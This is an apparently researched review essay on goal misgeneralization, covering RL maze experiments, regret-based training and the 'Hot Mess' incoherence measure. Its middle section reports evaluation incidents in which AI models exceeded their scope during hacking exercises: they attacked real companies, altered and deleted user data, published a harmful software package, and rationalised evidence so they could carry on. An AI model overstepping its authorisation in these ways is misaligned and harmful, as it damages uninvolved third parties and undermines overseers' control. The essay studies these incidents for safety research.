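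The agent generally ignored the coin. It dodged the enemies, cleared the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, sometimes bumping into the coin and picking it up. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and got the same result. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an ordinary agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline, and that margin may have come from avoiding lava and monsters rather than looking for the coin.

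Langosco and colleagues also produced a capability failure in the same game by changing the contrast of the image the agent received. They then tried to distinguish the two kinds of failure by calculating, from a path across a grid, the probability that the walker was heading for some square rather than following fixed reactions to whatever was in front of it. One walker kept going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved, and its probability of pursuing a goal was 0.9999. Another moved at random unless it reached a route it had memorised, and its probability was 0.07. The team scripted these paths, so the results validate the measure but do not show how often trained agents fail in each way.

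In a second game, the agent learned to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When the cheese was somewhere else, the agent still went to the corner. In a variant, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It reliably went for the gem, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

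In the third game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In the test the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. It earned much less than in training. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the edge of the screen. A sceptic could fairly count that as a loss of skill, since the agent could never pick those keys up.

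The coin agent also had no single goal. It has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is coming. The critic gave high estimates at the end of a level whether or not a coin was there, peaking just before the end wall. When the team let the agent pass through that wall, the actor kept moving right all 114 times, although an actor with the critic's preference should have stopped at the wall or turned back. So the two parts favoured different things, neither of them the coin, and the agent still played well.

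### Settling the goal did not improve the skill

For comparison, Koch and colleagues trained several agents on sets of levels that determined the goal, by placing the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. Placing it randomly in even 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it.

One reader of the results noticed that these agents died or got stuck more often than the agent with the unsettled goal, although they should have done so less often if unsettled goals made plans worse. The reader suggested that they had learned that running right was not enough before they were good at anything harder. Reaching a coin in an odd place may also take more skill than running to the end.

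This fits the argument that experience corrects skills more reliably than goals. During training, touching lava always ended the level, but ignoring the coin brought no penalty as long as the coin was at the end of the level.

A little variety in the training examples can also help an agent generalize beyond them. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level, and it went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

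### Preferences among unfamiliar objects

The wrong goal in the coin game is easy to describe. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines whether agents behave erratically in situations where their training gave no guidance.

Brown and Young's agents moved through small mazes to find an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. 108 agents trained on either one object or two in succession. Another 190 trained in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then tested all 298 agents on every pairing of 24 objects, 276 pairs in total. The 24 objects featured one colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes and had 200 moves to reach one of the objects.

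Brown and Young tested whether an agent's choices were coherent by giving each object a score, as chess federations do for players. Under this system odds multiply, so if an agent picks A over B three times as often as the reverse, and B over C three times as often, it should pick A over C nine times as often. An erratic agent would break this pattern. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were right 89.73% of the time.

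An agent can have coherent preferences and still lack the skill to pursue them, because it can also reach neither object. Brown and Young do not report how often this happened overall, but they set the score for reaching nothing at zero and found that most objects scored below it on average, which means agents typically did not pursue them. A competent agent could cross one of these mazes many times in 200 moves, so an agent that reached nothing either was not interested in the objects or got lost, and the scores do not show which. The sceptics could therefore be partly right, since many of these agents may have resembled the port agent under the strict rule, which does no harm and looks broken.

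When agents had preferences, shape usually mattered more than colour, though this depended on the object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

Early goals persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, even though the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new goal. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly strengthened the preference for red.

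### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values. It then simulates training in stages. Each stage raises the values of the goal's features, fastest for the most noticeable ones, until the goal's total value is high enough. The next stage starts with the resulting values.

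In a simplified version, training continues until the goal is worth 3, and crosses gain value twice as fast as red or diamonds do. An agent that trains on a red cross ends up valuing red at 1 and crosses at 2. An agent that trains on a red diamond ends up valuing each feature at 1.5. If that agent then trains on a red cross, that object is already worth 1.5 because it is red, so training adds only another 1.5, with 0.5 going to red and 1 to crosses.

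| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the table reproduces the main findings. Diamonds keep their value after the goal changes, the shared colour gains value, and the cross gains less when it comes second.

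The method gives each object a weight equal to the exponential of its value, and gives the option of reaching nothing a weight of 1. The predicted probability of each outcome is its share of the total weight. For example, when the agent that trained only on a red cross is offered a blue cross, with a value of 2, and a red diamond, with a value of 1, the weights are e² ≈ 7.4, e¹ ≈ 2.7 and 1 for reaching neither. The method therefore predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross about 67% of the time, the red diamond 24% and neither 9%.

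The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. It correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 87.71% of comparisons, again excluding near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers this to 79.03%. Brown and Young tuned the method on the same agents whose behavior it predicted, but its average error rose by only about 1% when they tested it on agents they had left out of the tuning.

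A version of the method that considered only the last goal was right 77.28% of the time, so an agent's earlier training clearly matters. The order of the stages matters much less, since a version that ignored it scored 87.10%.

### The effect of luck

Brown and Young trained each agent only once. Since training depends partly on chance, a second run might have produced different preferences. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) by training over 1,000 agents on a simplified version of the maze with the yellow line.

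Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents identically except for the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of training. Most agents stayed skilled and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

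The explanation seems to lie in how a computer stores colour. The agent receives an image as three separate grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line from either one. An agent that relies on the red grid will hardly detect a green line, but it can still find a yellow gem. Which grid an agent came to rely on was arbitrary, and agents trained against a plain black background split roughly evenly between preferring red lines and green ones. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely a side effect of which grid an agent relied on, although this did not explain every agent's behaviour.

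Among another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, a few behaved unlike any of the others. One was the only highly capable agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were lines of pure red, green or blue. A developer who had trained only a handful of agents would probably not have seen either.

These results limit what one can conclude from Brown and Young's success. Their method predicts a typical agent well, but it would miss a rare agent with the same training history. Their finding that shape matters more than colour may not hold in other mazes, since the first maze agent appeared to follow colour.

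### Training on the levels that expose a wrong goal

If developers cannot predict an agent's goal well enough, they can try to correct it during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose doing this with regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best score anyone could get. For a policy π in a level θ,

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the average score on the intended goal and the maximum is over all policies π′.

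Suppose the best possible score in every level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels. An agent that always goes to the corner scores 1 in 99% of levels and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.99. If ordinary training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best, this agent passes. Minimax regret training instead has an opponent choose the levels and rewards it for finding those with the most regret. The opponent will show the agent only levels where the cheese is away from the corner. The agent scores 0 there, so its regret is 1, and it fails until it learns to go to the cheese.

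Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, then its score on the intended goal is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels. They assume that the policy can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has no regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε, whichever of the levels are used after training.

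The theorem assumes that the opponent can find the revealing levels and that the reward is correct in them. It does not cover situations outside the set of levels, or an evaluator who scores the rare cases wrongly.

They tested the idea in three grid mazes. In one the cheese was usually in a corner, in another it was usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. Under ordinary training, agents pursued the wrong goal until revealing levels made up about 10% of the total, or about 1% in the maze with the dish. These agents still scored well on the proxy goal in the revealing levels, further evidence that their skill had survived. The threshold evidently varies between environments, since 2% made a large difference in CoinRun.

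Regret-based training worked even when revealing levels were rarer. In the maze with the corner, every version trained agents to go to the cheese when 1% of levels were revealing. The best version succeeded in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each level exactly. In practice, a training system usually has to estimate that score from the best result so far. In the game with keys and chests, agents rarely scored well in the revealing levels by chance, so the estimates were too low and the opponent overlooked those levels. One regret-based method then did worse than ordinary training. Methods that could only replay or slightly alter existing levels also failed when revealing levels were too rare to turn up.

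### What the two sides can take from this

These experiments are evidence against the loose-plan version. Agents kept running, dodging and finding their way when their training had left the goal open, and settling the goal did not make the coin agent less clumsy. A defender could reply that these agents hardly plan. An agent can run to the right without representing what lies at the end, but in a long campaign it would have to represent its target and check its progress.

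Some evidence supports this reply. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining a future state and then trying to reach it. Sometimes the imagined state is impossible, or the agent cannot reach it from its current position. Most of the agents accepted such targets without checking them, which often made them act erratically, much as the loose-plan version predicts for an agent sent to the missing Berth 12.

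However, Zhao also found that training a separate part of the agent to identify and reject infeasible targets significantly improved the performance of several kinds of planning agent. Developers have good reason to adopt a change like this, since it makes their products work better. Erratic planning may therefore protect people from today's clumsier agents but not from later ones.

Those who think an unsettled goal is dangerous are right that an agent can stay skilled even when it doesn't pursue the intended goal, but the strongest claims about unpredictability do not fit the evidence. Brown and Young knew only what an agent had trained on, yet they correctly predicted which of two unfamiliar objects it would choose in 88% of comparisons. This also counts against treating every goal that fits the training as equally likely. Still, that accuracy is a poor safety standard if the agent chooses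 the solvent in one of the remaining comparisons, and an average can hide rare agents like Ramanauskas and Şimşek's.

### From mazes to language models

The mazes show that an agent can lose the intended goal without losing its skill. One clear case is enough to establish this, and the result does not depend on the agent being simple. But nothing suggests that the details would carry over to a language model, such as the need for randomly placed coins in 2% of training or the preference for shape over colour.

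Language models also differ from the coin agent, which had only seen coins at the end of a level, so nothing in its experience distinguished the two. A language model has read a great deal about what people want and can often work out that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin. This should rule out many crude proxy goals, though a model that understands the intended goal may still pursue another.

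The persistence of early goals may carry over better to language models, because developers train them in several stages, some of which are meant to shape the models' values. If the pattern holds, late safety training could leave earlier tendencies in place, and it might teach less than developers expect when an existing tendency already earns the reward. Brown and Young present their work as groundwork for studying this in advanced systems. They tested one kind of network in one kind of maze, with at most two training stages.

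Ramanauskas and Şimşek cite evidence that luck affects language models too. Sellam and colleagues found that models with the same training but different random seeds varied in how strongly they showed gender bias, with visible outliers. But nobody can afford to train a leading model 500 times to look for outliers, and a conclusion about one trained model might not hold for the next, even if the developer repeated the training exactly.

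Minimax regret would also be harder to apply. Regret would be difficult to estimate because no program can calculate the best possible answer to a request for legal advice or a research plan, the way one can calculate the best route through a maze. The opponent would also need to invent realistic situations that expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at this, but that would help only if the reward in those situations was correct.

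## What AI agents did when their assigned target could not be reached

Several language models have been assigned targets they could not reach. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a secret, known as the flag. According to the prompts, this was a simulation and the model had no internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the test machines online, and in three incidents a model got into a real organisation's systems.

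Anthropic thought at the time that this was closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and judged the models more harshly in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It concluded that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. Where the two accounts differ, the September one is better supported because it draws on experiments as well as the models' written reasoning.

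### What became of the targets

| Model | What became of its assigned target | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Still there, but the model could not find the flag | Attacked a real company with a nearly identical name |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Still there, but the model chose a plan that went through the internet | Published harmful software in a real public repository |
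| Internal research model | Shut down automatically after 24 hours | Attacked unrelated systems with nearby network addresses |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made unreachable by the model's own mistake | Attacked an unrelated organisation's machine |

Only the last two models lost their target altogether. Opus 4.7 was more like an agent that finds no barge at Berth 12 and looks for another berth with that name.

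None of the prompts listed the systems that were in bounds. This hardly matters in a properly sealed exercise, where every machine a model can reach belongs to the exercise, so "attack what the organisers meant" and "attack whatever you can reach" give the same targets. Here, the open connection let the models reach machines outside the exercise, so the two rules gave different targets. Nobody has shown that training taught the models to attack whatever they could reach, but Anthropic concluded in July that they had assumed everything within reach was in scope.

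### A company with the same name

Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a particular user of a fictional company's chat application. After attacking the right target for about 1,800 actions without success, it searched for anything else that belonged to the company and found a real company's website. It downloaded the real users' records and altered some of them. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also deleted an account. It stopped when the company's system no longer responded. In the other three runs, it confused the same two companies.

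The name in the prompt did refer to something. On the causal account of names, it referred to the company that the people who wrote the exercise had invented and given that name, not to a real company that shared it. A descriptivist would agree if the description was "the company of that name in this exercise". But if the model was using something like "the company of that name that I can reach", the real company also fit. Neither theory determines which description guided the model.

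Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour by resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a record, often with the evidence edited, to see what changes its behaviour. For example, researchers might copy the record up to the moment when Opus 4.7 found the real website, add new evidence, and let the model continue many times. Another model then judges how often Opus 4.7 still takes the harmful action. In longer reruns, a model also generates the replies from other computers. Resampling does not depend on the model's own explanation of its actions, which may leave out things that mattered.

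The researchers tried three changes: a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, a notice on the company's system that access was not permitted, and a message from the operator (the party running the model) prohibiting access.

| Version of the record | Only read pages or data | Went further, for example by changing data | Total that acted against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
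| Unchanged | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Sign that the company was real | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Notice that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the 69% was reading, which could mean looking at public pages or at users' data. All the figures are multiples of 1/48, which suggests 48 reruns of each version. If so, 69% and 67% differ by one rerun, while the notice reduced the more aggressive cases from ten to one.

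The registration record made no difference because the model already accepted that the company was real. When researchers interrupted the attack to ask, it identified the company as real 89% of the time and claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time, and it never denied having it. Its most common explanation was that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers. But when researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that it had no permission. It questioned ownership or authorisation without prompting in only 1.5% of reruns.

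Mentioning permission evidently changed Opus 4.7's behaviour, but the experiment does not fully show why. The model may have held back because it lacked permission, or because the notice refusing access indicated that the company was not part of the exercise. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the company is unrelated to the exercise but lets anyone test its security. A model pursuing only its assigned target should then stop, while one constrained only by permission might continue.

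### The same evidence in and out of the task

Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions and soon decided to publish a harmful package in the repository that supplies most Python software. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Publishing the package took more than 1,300 further actions, including a search for money to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and one of them gave the model a way into a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security firms that examine new packages in isolation, which limited the harm.

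To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, researchers showed each result it had received during the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

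This comparison probably overstates the bias a little. The copies had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Unlike the copies, the original model had also read a false statement about internet access in its prompt, which gave it some reason to doubt what it saw. But it explained away most of the evidence, and one sentence in a prompt should not have outweighed so many contrary results.

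As the task went on, the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers to researchers' questions acknowledged this. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that no operator would read, compared with 13% otherwise.

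Acknowledging that the target might be real had little effect on what the model did. In reruns from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, extra signs of a real internet raised the share in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went outside the exercise about 45% of the time, as it had before. When it was told bluntly that the connection led to a live computer on the public internet, not a replica, it never published by its original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

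In five places, the model saw signs that the internet was real and reasoned that its next step would work either way. Anthropic notes that the model was not considering a harmful action in any of these cases. The reasoning was correct, because a good copy of a server replies just as the real one would. For the same reason, nothing in the task would have exposed the model's mistaken belief that the internet was simulated. Experience corrects false beliefs when they make an agent fail, but this belief did not hinder the agent, and the consequences fell on other people.

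Instructions about scope quickly became less effective. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to leave all other systems alone was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the internal model.

### Looking for another target

The internal research model, which is about as capable as Mythos 5, had been working on its exercise normally when the test environment switched its target off. Nobody told the model, and it went looking for the missing machine. It spent a long time testing whether the internet it had found was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed nearby machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company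 out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the fact that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. But in reruns starting from the moment of recognition, that model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions carried the same independent chance, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and about a 90% chance within 400. If a model that carries on once is likely to keep carrying on, however, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

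In the next experiment, researchers replayed the period in which the model was deciding whether the internet was real, this time showing it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model understood the evidence and did not attack anything, but in every rerun it continued the exercise by starting to search for a different, simulated target that might count.

The model behaved differently when it was allowed to quit. In another set of reruns, the instructions allowed it to end the task without penalty, using a command and a valid reason, if a fault had made the task impossible. It quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the reruns started later, as it was debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

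Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model was at least somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real. Alternatively, the new instructions may have given it a second, easier way to complete the assignment. On either reading, the model's search for a substitute depended on instructions that allowed only one way to succeed.

The early version of Opus 4.6 cut off its own access to its target by giving the target a network address that another machine was using. It saw that the task was now impossible and used a command to abort, but a fault in the test software kept the exercise running. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outside organisation's machine, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic has not rerun this case, so nobody knows whether a working abort command would have prevented the attack.

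### Substitution, false belief or recklessness

The right remedy depends on why the models did this. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a simple filter may stop a confused model, but a model that is deliberately subverting its overseers will get around it. None of the four models seems to have been pursuing a hidden aim. They all kept working on the exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

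One explanation is that when the assigned target was gone or had yielded nothing, the model looked for something similar enough to stand in for it. This accounts well for Opus 4.7's choice of a company with the right name, and for the internal model's search for another target even after it had understood that the internet was real. It doesn't explain the attacks themselves, because a model can look for a replacement and still check that it is allowed to touch what it finds.

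The explanation that the models mistook a real target for a simulated one fits the internal model best. It backed off every time researchers started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never when they started it with a statement that the internet was simulated. The explanation fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model often kept going after acknowledging that the target might be real. It does not fit Opus 4.7, which knew it was attacking a real company and was wrong only about having permission.

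That leaves recklessness about permission. The models did not stop to ask whether they were allowed to act as they did. Opus 4.7 is the clearest case, and the early Opus 4.6 never questioned its authorisation. The models treated the absence of a prohibition as consent, but they were not indifferent to permission, since they usually obeyed explicit prohibitions.

A second set of incidents supports this explanation. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get a harmful change accepted into software maintained by someone unconnected to the tests. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so a false statement that they had none cannot explain their actions.

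In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran that case in a simulation. To the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. About four were enough for Mythos 5 to say more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. It mostly stopped only when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and it still attacked in 3 of those 25 reruns.

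This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that one blunt statement about the real internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing its package. But the two experiments used different tasks, and the position of the information may also have mattered. Anthropic put its statement directly before the model's next action, while Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary that the model could read and later disregard, much as it did the reminders about scope.

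The explanations work best together. An unsettled goal helps explain where the models went when they could not finish the exercise as intended. A convenient belief, either that nothing was real or that everything was permitted, then removed their reason to hold back. Better instructions would have helped with both. Anthropic now tells its testing partners to state what is in and out of scope, to check that each task can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims ("You do not have internet access"), according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). If a claim turns out to be false, the model has to guess its purpose.

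The incidents also count against the argument that AI systems with indeterminate goals are harmless because their plans will be unfocused. The internal model was badly wrong about its surroundings and still broke into someone's system. Mythos 5 kept to one plan through more than a thousand actions and many obstacles.

### How far the evidence reaches

Seven runs are too few to estimate a rate. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, but most of those runs probably offered no comparable opportunity. The reruns provide a larger sample, but they start from records in which a model was already well on its way to doing harm, or possibly doing it. Other models did most of the grading, and the researchers could not check every judgment by hand.

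The exercise had also asked the models to break into computers. A model that attacks the wrong company during a hacking exercise might never attack one while drafting a contract. The safeguards that normally block such activity were off, and Anthropic found that one of them, a filter for Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But models also overstep boundaries outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data-engineering tasks that no model could complete within its permitted environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs.

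A developer that investigates itself has reasons to be lenient, but Anthropic revised its verdict against its own interest. Its *System Card* (2026) for two later models also cited the incidents in raising the estimated risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". The British work is only a partial outside check, because it concerns a different incident and its researchers shared findings with the company while working.

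METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is responsible for the fuller check. Anthropic has agreed to give it wide access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. METR's October publication about Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), does not fill this role because it relied entirely on the company's own risk report, and the company had the right to veto publication.

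### Newer models

Anthropic tested later models in simulated exercises that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to interpret because the program running the exercise was meant to provoke bad behaviour, and because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly concluding that their surroundings were fake.

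Reruns of the original records also showed improvement, though it was uneven. Starting from the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company, Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed about 82% of the time and Opus 5 a little under half the time, compared with about 17% for Opus 4.7 itself. Starting from the point where the internal model was about to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never refrained.

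Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The six included Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and two OpenAI models. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, possibly in part because it more often suspected that somebody was testing its alignment. The researchers advise evaluators to take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model has correctly concluded that it is in a simulation, because models sometimes conclude this wrongly.

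Training can apparently reduce the problem. Anthropic has built tasks that are impossible for a legitimate reason and that reward a model only for accepting failure. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version of Mythos 5 trained on more tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries averaged 2.8, while the released version averaged 4.1. During development, Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these tasks and another without them. The version without them was also penalized for asking unnecessary clarifying questions. Employees found it much more usable, so the company released it, but it now regards leaving the tasks out as a mistake.

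## Whether a system without one settled goal would take dangerous steps consistently

Mythos 5 kept to one plan for more than a thousand actions, but it had a single assignment throughout. A system without one settled goal might do damage one day, undo it the next, and never get far with anything that takes a month. This claim is more modest than the loose-plan version because the system may still be skilled at each step, even if the steps don't produce lasting progress. The opposing argument is that very different goals can call for the same step, so a system could take that step every time without having one goal.

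### Errors that line up and errors that scatter

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal at all. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how widely individual results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence, the study's main measure, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

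Suppose three crane agents try to set containers down on a painted mark, and we score each attempt by the square of the container's distance from the mark in metres.

| Where the agent sets containers down | Average position | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 m east | 2 m east | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Half 2 m east, half 2 m west | On the mark | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
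| Half 3 m east, half 1 m west | 1 m east | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.8 |

The first two agents miss by the same distance every time, but the first always misses in the same direction and gradually builds a neat stack in the wrong place, while the second misses in scattered directions and never builds a stack. If a dangerous plan also needs many steps that build on one another, scattered errors are much less worrying than consistent ones.

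Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, whose weights anyone can download. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about the model's attitudes to things such as its own survival. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question. They also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

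In every setting, the share of a model's error that came from variance grew as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions also take longer, so the team compared attempts at the same question. Errors were more scattered when the model reasoned longer than usual, although longer and shorter attempts were right about equally often.

Model size had less consistent effects. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became less scattered on easy questions but more scattered on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger networks reduced their bias much faster than their variance, meaning they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to achieve it reliably.

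Hägele and colleagues take this as some evidence that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

However, every task in the study with a measurable bias had a well-defined right answer, and the team believes the training objectives for these tasks were not meaningfully wrong. A model answering a chemistry question is rarely in the coin agent's situation, where training rewards two goals equally. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is wrong, bias will come to dominate as models improve, because the other sources of error will shrink.

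### Objections to the measure

One published critique disputes the definition of incoherence. The score measures the share of a model's error that is random, regardless of how often the model is wrong, so a very accurate model that makes one random mistake in a million scores 1, while a broken model that answers "B" to everything scores 0. A consistent error also doesn't imply a wrong goal, since a weak model may get the same question wrong every time because it doesn't know the answer. Finally, the score doesn't measure how consistently a system works when it succeeds, which is what matters if it is succeeding at something harmful.

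The team has since revised its summary to clarify that the measure concerns only errors. But one of the researchers defended the measure's relevance to safety, arguing that if a capable model's failures are mostly variance, any unintended goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across copies or from one hour to the next. This is reasonable, though it assumes that failures on exam questions resemble failures in which a model pursues the wrong goal.

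A second critique is that the experiments show that long reasoning and scattered errors go together, but not that long reasoning makes a model lose its direction. Because of how a question is built, a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to reach more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case longer attempts would scatter more whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out. Another critique, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

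The models also date from summer 2025, when the team did the research. A 2026 re-measurement, *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a flaw that affects the comparison of sizes. When each attempt counts as one firm answer to a multiple-choice question, the "average" answer is almost the same as the most common answer. If m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and c is the share that give the correct one, bias² is roughly proportional to m − c, and variance to 1 − m.

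Suppose a small model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. Its bias² is proportional to 0.2 and its variance to 0.4, so its error-incoherence is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A larger model gives the correct answer 90% of the time. Its bias² is 0 and its variance is proportional to 0.1, so its error-incoherence is 1. The larger model is less coherent by this measure, even though it repeats the same answer more often.

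*An Investigation of Model Coherence* reports four alternative measures of inconsistency, all of which fall from the smallest model to the largest in every family tested, including Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, for which the original measure rises. This removes much of the support for the idea that larger models are less consistent. The finding about long reasoning is better supported, because Hägele and colleagues also obtained it on software repairs, where they scored the results differently.

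Even if long tasks produce scattered errors, their effect on a plan depends on whether the system can correct them. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time. Without correction, it completes the plan about 36% of the time. If it can notice a failed step and retry it once, it succeeds about 95% of the time. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance as expected, but they point out that a system acting in the world often cannot undo an action. Scattered errors should therefore offer the most protection when each step of a plan allows only one attempt, and little when steps can be retried many times.

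### Following a goal with a blurred map

A system may also look aimless because it is pursuing a goal with a poor picture of its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, first released in February 2026, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. The model was given a whole grid maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls. The researchers used a standard search program to work out the best moves.

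The model chose a best move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% of the time in the largest. It always did so on open floors, but only 67% of the time among the densest walls. Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's mistakes came from the difficulty of the maze rather than from a bias toward one direction.

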